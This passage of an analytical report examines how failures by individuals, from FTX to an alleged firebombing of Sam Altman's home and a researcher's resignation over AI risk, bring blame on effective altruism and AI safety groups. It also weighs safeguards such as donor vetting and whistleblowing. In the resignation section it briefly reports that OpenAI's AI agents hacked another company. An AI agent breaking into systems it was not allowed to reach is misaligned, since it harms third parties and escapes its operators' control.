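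In the first of the document's three parts, he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who seemed to be AI executives, directors and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, Newsday reported. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and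 was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Police may not think he acted alone. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

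Two days after the fire, somebody apparently shot a gun near Altman's home, and it looked like a second attack. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had nothing to do with Altman, so it shouldn't count as an attack on him.

#### What connected the suspect to AI safety groups

Moreno-Gama had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI says he posted 34 messages in about two years, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, which is the group's normal practice when it bans someone. The moderator stopped when colleagues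 realised that investigators might need them.

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined the public forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests outside AI companies. Stop AI says that he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* (Duffy) reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing an insurance executive, in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast.

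These links show that he spent time among people who feared AI, not that he belonged to an organisation. The FBI's complaint names no AI safety group. Most of what is known about his place in the two groups comes from the groups themselves, which have an interest in minimising it. However, PauseAI disclosed the number of messages and its own warning, and other members of the public server could contradict its account.

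An earlier incident had a much closer link. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He had earlier been involved in PauseAI. Its American director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she had kicked him and his co-founder out because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

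#### Who took the blame

PauseAI, Stop AI and PauseAI's largest funder, the non-profit Future of Life Institute, all condemned the attack, but some people still blamed the wider movement. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). NonZero Newsletter reports that he also pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The opinion site Garry's List blamed the movement's donors as well as its language, and claimed that the suspect had read such rhetoric and concluded that killing Altman was self-defence.

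The critics' best argument is that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence, as the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman. This argument doesn't depend on membership, and the document gives it some support because its alleged author wrote about extinction and murder together. In that respect the link between the ideas and the act is more direct than at FTX, where Bankman-Fried never said that effective altruism justified taking deposits.

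But the belief alone predicts very little. If Politico's September poll is right, roughly 160 million American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Weiss-Blatt might reply that she means people who think extinction is near and almost certain, a much smaller group. Nobody knows how large that group is, or whether its members are more violent than other frightened people. The suspect's mental illness, if the defence is right, is another possible explanation. Several people also pointed out to Krishnan that the heads of AI companies, including Altman, have warned of disaster too.

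OpenAI's staff also disagreed among themselves. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, said that some of the critics' ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected publicly to lumping all critics together as doomers, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

The harm people described was small. Elmore had been preparing a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to spend part of that week answering questions about a man she didn't know. Some Stop AI members were anxious about being associated with the attack. Doug McAdam, a sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that a violent fringe can even make moderates more credible. That may have happened here, but nobody has shown that it did. ABC7 San Francisco's report on the July hearing was mostly about the suspect's mental health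 and mentioned no AI safety group.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He wanted the companies to agree to slow down together, and thought a temporary halt to improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

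Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), published two days later, says that 100 million people had seen his posts. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* gives more than 125 million views for one of them. There were probably fewer people than views, since one person can see a post several times, but very few warnings about AI have reached so many people.

Unlike Bankman-Fried, Coxon mainly risked his own money. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. He therefore gave up his shares, whose potential value was not reported.

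The warning benefited others by drawing further admissions from inside the company, so readers didn't have to rely only on an employee who was leaving after four months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at over 10%, as insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reported. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to solve the problem for superintelligence.

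The resignation's effect is harder to judge. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days later, but he might have written it anyway. He had signed an open letter on the same subject in July, and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company that month.

The warning helped to provoke the government's campaign against effective altruism. The accounts in Mint, insider.gr and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* do not describe Coxon as an effective altruist, so the movement was harmed by the actions of someone who may never have belonged to it.

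#### Was it coordinated?

Influencers on X suspected that the September warnings were an organised campaign, and the timing looks suggestive. In July, senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter about buying time to deal with the risks. Coxon asked for much the same in September, a senior colleague supported him within about a day, and Amodei's essay followed that week.

But people who work in the same field and see the same hack often raise the alarm at about the same time. Many of them had already signed the July letter, so Coxon didn't need anybody to give him the idea. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about the pressure to do so later. Someone staging a scandal would probably have made a stronger accusation. Hubinger's reply is also strange as company publicity, because he said publicly that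 his employer had no solution to its central problem.

Giving up his shares is good evidence against the theory that he was advertising Anthropic, since he no longer gains if its value rises. It is much weaker evidence against coordination with outside campaigners, who could have encouraged him for idealistic reasons. He may well have talked to friends before he resigned, as most people would. To show more than that, the critics would need messages, payments or shared drafts, not just a map of who funds whom.

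### Comparing the four cases

| | FTX | OpenAI board | Attack on Altman's home | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A famous founder and a few colleagues | Four directors | Allegedly one man with no public standing | One researcher |
| In the movement? | Yes | Two of the four had close ties | Posted on public AI safety forums, held no role | No link reported |
| Lawful? | No | Yes | No, if prosecutors are right | Yes |
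| Who else took the blame? | Effective altruists | Effective altruists | "Doomers" and AI safety groups | Effective altruists and AI safety groups |
| Cost to others | Lost grants, repayments, fewer pledges and donors | Two cautious directors gone, wider cost unmeasured | Staff time and worry, wider cost unmeasured | Hostility from the government, along with more attention to the risk |
| For how long? | Recruiting recovered in 2025, some legal costs lasted two years | Unknown | Unknown, probably short | Too early to tell |

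People evidently blame a movement even when no one has committed a crime, since the board and Coxon both acted lawfully. Critics also held the movement responsible for the firebombing within days, although the man accused of it had no role in any AI safety group.

In all four cases, critics could explain the act by pointing to an idea. Bankman-Fried had talked about expected value, Toner about the board's mission, and the suspect and Coxon about extinction. Some who made the connection had reasons to want others to believe it. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, and Krishnan was a technology investor as well as a White House adviser. This doesn't make them wrong, but it suggests that blame spreads more easily when an opponent is already looking for a reason to criticize the movement.

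The most serious documented harm had more to do with money than with ideas. Of the four cases, only FTX left charities with grants to repay and projects without funding. These losses would have happened even if no newspaper had mentioned Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism. In the other three cases, charities could lose goodwill but owed no money as a result.

How typical the person seemed may also matter. The alleged attack was violent, but it seems to have affected AI safety groups less than FTX did, perhaps because a young man who posted 34 messages on a public server is easy to dismiss as an outsider. Bankman-Fried was much harder to disown because the movement had held him up as an example for years.

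### The failures that nobody noticed

This report includes these four cases because they made international news. The table leaves out failures that drew little attention, so it is a poor guide to how often one member's failure harms a whole movement. If members of a movement had 100 serious failures in ten years and outsiders blamed the movement for four of them, someone who studied only those four would find blame every time, although the true rate would be 4%. Other researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety before Coxon did, and news of most of those departures reached far fewer people.

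The selection can also make unrelated things look related. Imagine 1,000 failures, in which 10% involve a famous person or company, 10% involve a crime, and the two are unrelated. If the press covers only failures with at least one of these features, it covers 190. Of the 100 famous cases, 10 involve crimes. The other 90 all do, because they would not have been covered otherwise. A reader would wrongly conclude that failures by obscure people are more likely to involve a crime than failures by famous ones. The table shows a little of this pattern, which may mean nothing: an obscure suspect is accused of a serious crime, while a well-known company's board broke no law.

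A failure can also do lasting harm without anybody publicly blaming the group, and these cases leave out that kind of harm. For example, an official who stops answering a charity's emails after a scandal rarely announces it. The four cases are also linked, so they provide less evidence than four independent ones would. The board crisis came two weeks after the FTX verdict, and the critics of September 2026 could draw on everything that had happened before.

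Barnett and King avoided much of this problem by choosing chemical accidents in which someone had been hurt, whether or not other firms suffered. A comparable study of effective altruism or AI safety would start with a list of failures from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as grant-makers' records of projects that ended badly. It would then count how many of those failures led anyone else to lose a donor, a recruit or a meeting.

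## Ways to keep one member's failure from spreading, and what they cost

Some safeguards keep a future culprit from gaining money and fame. Others limit the blame and debts that fall on other people after a scandal. Effective altruists had a chance to distance themselves from Bankman-Fried in 2018, four years before FTX collapsed.

### The early warnings about Bankman-Fried

In April 2018, four executives of Alameda Research called Bankman-Fried to a meeting and offered to buy him out if he resigned. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes a document they had prepared, in which they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so the management team resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30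 employees.

Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda and previously run CEA, was among those who left. According to TIME's sources, she and others warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that Bankman-Fried could not be trusted. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that CEA's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried stayed on the board of CEA's American charity until 2019.

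Nobody who gave these warnings predicted the fraud, which prosecutors say began in 2019. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former Alameda employee, points out that people who quit before FTX existed had no first-hand knowledge of its later dealings with Alameda. But they had complained about sloppy accounts and dishonesty, and both turned out to matter.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill explains why he discounted the complaints about Bankman-Fried. He had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and always wanted to double down. The people who left Alameda also expected it to fail. When Alameda and FTX became hugely successful, MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. In 2022 some of the critics advised the FTX Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX.

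This reasoning confuses Alameda's prospects with Bankman-Fried's honesty. Alameda's profits showed that the critics were wrong about its prospects, but a dishonest person can run a profitable firm. The critics' later behaviour is also weak evidence because, as one commenter replied to MacAskill, staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money. MacAskill's summary of what he heard doesn't mention dishonesty, which TIME's sources say Mac Aulay raised specifically. The two accounts may never be fully reconciled, since much of the evidence is people's memory of private conversations.

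Another commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% chance per year of losing customers' funds, and lowered this to 5% in March 2022. That month, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of any default on customers' funds that year at 1.3%. The commenter was worried about hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and despite these worries lost some savings when FTX went bankrupt. They had told one person about several concerns, but that person later remembered hardly any of them.

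Several independent warnings can justify much more suspicion than any one of them alone. Suppose a charity's director thinks there is a 2% chance that a donor is dishonest, and then hears a complaint that is three times as likely if the donor is dishonest. Her estimate should rise to about 6%. Three such complaints, each with its own evidence, should raise it to about 36%. But if all three describe the same quarrel, the second and third add little. Many of the 2018 warnings came from one quarrel, but the concerns of 2021 had other sources, so someone who collected them all would have had good reason to worry.

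It wasn't clear whose job that was. One commenter had taken concerns to CEA's community health team but found it had too few resources. Another replied that the team dealt mainly with problems between people and wasn't equipped to judge a business.

A 5% or 10% risk would not have justified a public accusation, but it would have justified smaller precautions. One was to keep FTX's name off the Future Fund, as the commenter who forecast 10% had recommended. Another was to advise charities not to spend money before they received it.

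### Checks on donors

A charity that refuses a dishonest donor's money has nothing to repay later, and gives outsiders one less reason to connect the two.

The movement already had such checks before FTX became a large donor, but they did not prevent it from taking FTX's money. In October 2020, American authorities charged Ben Delo, a major donor and co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, over failures to prevent money laundering. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations update on donations* (2020) describes the response in a later addition. By February 2021, an outside firm was researching everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, and another was tracing donations made in cryptocurrency. The policy also covered 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

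Zachary Robinson describes Effective Ventures' later reforms in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Staff had to check the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. They also gave more weight to judgements of character, and kept an internal list of people whose money they would not accept. At least one project decided not to approach a donor as a result.

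Robinson still doubts that these checks would have exposed FTX. The screening tool relies mainly on legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it is poor at finding people who haven't been caught. He thinks detecting the fraud would have taken at least an expert financial audit. Even an audit can falsely reassure people, since the commenter who forecast a loss of customers' funds had become less worried partly because FTX had obtained one.

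A charity could more easily have found out how FTX was run. MacAskill thinks it would have helped a lot to know that the company had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. A charity can ask about these things without accusing the donor of a crime, and can refuse a very large gift if the answers are bad.

Stricter checks also turn away honest donors. Suppose that 1 in 200 large donors is hiding a fraud, and that a check flags 30% of those donors and 5% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 large donors, it would flag one or two of the five hiding a fraud, along with about 50 honest ones. A charity that refused everyone flagged would lose the money from those honest donors and still accept money from three or four who were hiding a fraud.

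Small gifts may not be worth checking thoroughly. Creative Commons, a non-profit that provides free copyright licences, screens donors who give over $10,000, according to *Sample donor screening guidelines by the Creative Commons*. If a thorough check costs $2,000, it uses a fifth of a $10,000 gift but only 0.01% of a $20 million one. So a charity should put far more effort into checking its largest donors, who can also do it the most harm.

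Vetting can stop a dishonest person, but it also gives power to whoever does it, and a small group can use that power to exclude people it merely dislikes. Effective Ventures could judge donors on character without evidence of a crime, and a person on an internal list may never get the chance to reply. The charity also consulted CEA's community health team about candidates for its board.

### Limits on one person's fame

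A movement can make one member seem less typical by introducing journalists to many other members, and by not presenting a donor as a moral example just because he is rich.

A movement can take a donor's money without vouching for him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!", according to TIME. MacAskill could have made the introduction and said that he knew Bankman-Fried's plans for giving but not how he ran his company.

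The movement cannot fully control who becomes its public face. FTX ran advertisements in which Bankman-Fried said he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good". He could have paid for the advertisements even if no effective altruist organisation had mentioned him. Famous members also bring in recruits and donors, and some rich people may give less if nobody thanks them publicly.

MacAskill's prominence caused another problem. When FTX collapsed, he was the movement's best-known advocate, a trustee of Effective Ventures and an adviser to the FTX Future Fund. He took no part in Effective Ventures' decisions about FTX because of his conflicts of interest. On legal advice, he also said little for more than a year, although many outsiders would have asked him for an explanation. He now wishes he had started to leave Effective Ventures' board in 2017 or 2018, and plans to stay off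 boards for a while.

Spreading these roles around may also leave a movement with no leader to respond to a crisis. MacAskill came to favour having CEA manage the movement. One commenter thought the worst arrangement was an ambiguous one, in which members wait for an organisation to act while it denies being in charge.

### Separate organisations

Separate legal entities limit who must pay for a mistake. If one project accepts a fraudster's grant, the bankruptcy estate can sue that project but normally has no claim on the others.

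Effective Ventures lacked this protection because it housed about a dozen projects in two charities. It also had no policy for what to do if one project endangered the rest. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were spending reserves that nobody had assigned to them. Robinson calls this a clear mistake. The charities later required projects to hold enough money to survive a crisis, which also protects them if an honest donor goes broke.

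The shared structure also made it harder to speak publicly. In late 2022, Effective Ventures' staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. CEA might have gained from an open discussion, but a careless remark could have brought a lawsuit against every project in Effective Ventures, including those with no interest in talking about FTX. Robinson welcomed the break-up of Effective Ventures partly because an independent charity can decide for itself whether speaking is worth the risk.

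Independence is expensive if each project needs its own lawyer, accountants and board, and the smallest projects may go without good advice. In mid-2022 Effective Ventures had a single in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered all the projects operating in Britain. Robinson also found it hard to recruit trustees, whose boards met twice a week for many months after the collapse. All the trustees had changed by the time he described the reforms. The new trustees were chosen with more attention to integrity and experience of running organisations, but they had less memory of earlier crises.

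Separate entities don't protect charities that depend on the same donor, since all of them lose their income if he fails. They also do little to protect the charities' reputations, because a journalist who thinks of ten charities as one movement will probably still do so even if they file separate accounts.

### Separate names

An organisation can change its name to try to stop outsiders from grouping it with the culprit. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

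Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for changing its name have nothing to do with FTX. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had worked mainly for one foundation, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Good Ventures, but now advised many donors. For example, a dozen partners had joined it in a fund of over $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and the "Open" in its old name no longer suited a group that had once published notes of nearly every conversation with experts but had stopped doing so. In the new name, "co" refers to collaboration and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness.

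Coefficient Giving's explanation for its new name is plausible. The old name did not mention effective altruism, and the change came three years after the scandal, when work with other donors had grown. The explanation doesn't rule out other motives, since an organisation that wanted to escape a damaged reputation might not admit it. But Coefficient Giving (2025) also announced that its mission would stay the same, and according to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, it still funds effective altruist work on global catastrophic risks.

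The new name therefore gives little protection against a critic who traces the funding. The new website also shows selected grants for each fund instead of one central database. There may be good reasons for this, but a suspicious reader could think it was meant to make the connections harder to find.

Dario Amodei's case shows how little denying membership can achieve. He says he is not part of effective altruism, but The Standard reports that he once shared a home with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later married Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't make Amodei a member, and his denial may be entirely accurate, but the White House memo still counted him among the movement's builders. To avoid officials' criticism, he would probably have needed to drop his call to slow down AI as well as the label.

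*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, drafted in February 2023, argues that changing the movement's name would be deceptive and would not make its members behave better. It suggests recruiting directly for causes such as AI safety, but warns that a new AI safety community founded by effective altruists could have the same faults. A reply adds that a new field with the same leaders and donors might look like a rebranding, which could do more damage than the old name.

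A separate name is more convincing when it describes a real difference. A malaria charity that has never worked on AI can reasonably say so. An organisation that denies a connection it still relies on for money and staff risks a second scandal about the denial. People inside the movement may also trust each other less if they expect their colleagues to disown them in a crisis. MacAskill thinks the movement needs more people willing to defend it by name.

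### Criticism and disclosure

Early criticism can stop a failure before it grows. It can also show outsiders that the other members did not approve, which makes it harder to treat the culprit as typical.

Giving more power to central bodies could suppress the warnings they need. When a few people control a movement's jobs and grants, it is dangerous to criticise their friends. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged criticism, especially from those who hoped to work for its organisations. Someone who did warn others described Bankman-Fried's attitude as "I could destroy you".

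Confidentiality also held back information. *A personal reflection on SBF*, written in November 2022, was at first shelved because much of it was second-hand and had been shared in confidence. A confidential contact who is allowed to combine reports could help, since no one would have to prove a whole case alone. Effective Ventures has tried to make reporting safer by changing its whistleblowing policy, but that helps only if people trust whoever receives the reports.

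*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) describes a wider review, for which Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries. Wise worked at CEA and Donald at Open Philanthropy, two institutions that members had come to trust less. They knew the organisations well, but some members would probably have found an outside review more convincing.

After a scandal, lawyers usually want silence. MacAskill had a blog post ready by March 2023, but the law firm Mintz, which was still investigating for Effective Ventures, thought the post might influence other witnesses. He remembers Mintz indicating that it might resign if he published. One commenter agreed with staying silent because any apology would encourage the public to blame the movement for Bankman-Fried's crimes. Another replied that a movement looks guiltier the more it claims innocence without providing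 evidence.

Both have a point. A promise to publish whatever is safe to publish by a set date would leave lawyers some discretion without asking everyone else to wait indefinitely. MacAskill kept expecting to be able to speak within weeks, and says he should have planned for a wait of years.

A full public investigation would be harder. The Mintz investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees. Robinson opposes another investigation because people with useful information might share it only anonymously, and outsiders could not then check the findings. His objection is reasonable, but he runs CEA, which such an investigation would examine.

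False accusations can ruin honest people, and Robinson says that public criticism makes it harder to find good leaders. But staff who fear embarrassing the movement may hide small problems until they become large. It would be safer to reward people who report a problem early, even when it turns out to be minor.

### Asking the people exposed

A founder who consults others before taking a risk may discover a danger she has missed. She can also learn that the people who would share the blame don't want her to go ahead. Consulting them addresses the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone.

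*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* suggests a stronger norm against risky projects, with the movement giving more weight than before to anyone who thinks a project is harmful. Effective Ventures tried something similar on a small scale by letting the heads of its projects object to trustee candidates before it appointed them.

The rule for objections matters a great deal. Suppose a founder asks ten people, each of whom has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project and a 50% chance of objecting to a harmful one. If they judge independently:

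| Objections needed to stop a project | Good projects stopped | Harmful projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 99.9% |
| Three | 7% | 95% |

Letting any one person veto a project would therefore block most of the good ones, while requiring three objections would still stop nearly all the harmful ones. Requiring three objections works less well if the ten people read the same forum and repeat each other's opinions, and even less well if they all hope for the founder's money.

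Consultation works best when the founder asks others for their reasons and then decides. But if the people exposed to the risk would bear most of the harm, they should have more than an advisory role. Consultation takes time, and a founder with a commercial secret may not be able to describe the plan to many people.

### Too little caution or too much?

Some critics doubt that safeguards can make the movement safe enough to be worth expanding. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* argues that promoting effective altruism may inevitably produce harmful risk-taking, because the movement attracts people who think on a large scale, like long odds and are willing to break conventions. It suggests recruiting people for particular causes and letting the movement itself grow more slowly or shrink for a while.

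The movement helped launch Bankman-Fried's business. According to TIME, most of Alameda's early money came from two of the movement's donors, Luke Ding, who invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. TIME's sources think that raising nearly as much without such donors would have taken months and cost more. This suggests that recruiting ambitious people and funding them generously can cause harm, even if the movement never encouraged fraud.

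One commenter goes further and says that effective altruists are about one in a million people but were responsible for about a tenth of history's worst frauds. This comparison is weak because it depends on one case chosen after the event. The people behind the other frauds presumably belonged to small clubs or churches too, and the same calculation would make each of those groups look extremely dangerous.

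Another commenter thinks the movement has reacted too strongly, and compares effective altruists to someone who lends a friend a car and later learns that he used it to flee a robbery. In the commenter's view, they misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried's character but did not commit his crime, and he might well have founded an exchange and defrauded its customers without them. Nobody can test that last claim, but the early funding makes it harder to believe that the movement made no difference.

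MacAskill and one of his readers disagree about how careful ordinary members should be. MacAskill compares the question to driving on a road where the limit is 30 miles per hour and most people drive at 35. He thinks effective altruists could once drive at 35 too, but should now drive at 30 because outsiders have become more suspicious of them. The reader replied that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, that members should learn to stop colleagues like him, and that the movement would lose talented entrepreneurs if everybody became too cautious.

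The reader is right about where most of the danger comes from, since making a thousand careful researchers slightly more careful would not have stopped FTX. But small lapses may attract more blame after a major scandal, as accidents at chemical plants did after Bhopal, so MacAskill's advice could still make sense for people in public roles. Nobody seems to have counted the useful projects that fear of another scandal has prevented, and a movement that looks only at its scandals will tend to ask for too much caution.

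### A procedure for risky projects

Someone considering a risky project can take five steps:

1. Name the worst failure that could become public.
2. List everyone who would bear the cost, including people who never agreed to the risk.
3. Estimate how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.
4. Change the project to make the failure less likely or less harmful, then estimate again.
5. Ask the people exposed what they think, including some who don't depend on the project for money.

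A research start-up whose six employees test AI models for dangerous behaviour, for example, might run out of money, but its worst public failure would be to declare a model safe based on faked results. The damage would fall on anyone the model harmed, the companies that relied on the tests, the start-up's funders and other AI safety groups whose tests officials might then doubt.

If the chance of this is 1 in 500 over the company's life, and 1,000 other researchers would each lose 5% of a year's work, their expected loss is 0.1 years of work in total. The harm from the model itself could be much larger, so the founder should have an outside team repeat the most important tests before she announces the results, and let staff report problems directly to the board. She can then ask a rival testing group and a company that would use the results what else could go wrong. She should go ahead unless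 they find something serious.

Suppose a trading firm holds $1 billion of its customers' money and trades with leverage, meaning it borrows to make larger bets. If it borrows $4 for every $1 of its own, a 20% fall in its investments wipes out its own money. In the worst public failure, it secretly covers its losses with customers' deposits and cannot repay them. Customers, lenders and employees would suffer first. Charities might then have to return the firm's gifts, and other members of the founder's movement could lose donors and recruits.

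Suppose the chance of this is 2% a year, or about 10% over five years. If customers would lose half their money, their expected loss is about $48 million. If 4,000 other members would lose a tenth of their output for two years, their expected loss is about 77 years of work. The founder would not be entitled to gamble with his customers' deposits even if he hoped to donate more than enough to outweigh these losses. They gave him the money to keep safe, and he should not treat a good cause as a justification for stealing it.

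He should therefore place the deposits with an independent custodian that will not release them to cover trading losses. He should also borrow less, hire a chief financial officer, and appoint a board that can dismiss him. If these changes cut the risk to 0.2% a year, the customers' expected loss falls to about $5 million, and the other members' expected loss falls to about 8 years of work. The firm would probably earn less, and if it can't make a profit without access to the deposits, he should not open it.

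He can't interview every customer, but he can tell them plainly where their money is and pay an independent auditor to check. He should also ask for objections from former employees, lenders and the heads of charities that might receive his gifts. If several object for different reasons, he should stop until he has dealt with the problems.

The procedure relies on the founder's honesty, because a dishonest founder can write down any numbers he likes. A charity or investor should therefore ask for proof of the custodian, the board and the audit before taking the founder's money or giving him any. An honest founder who never intends to touch the deposits loses little by giving up the ability to do so.
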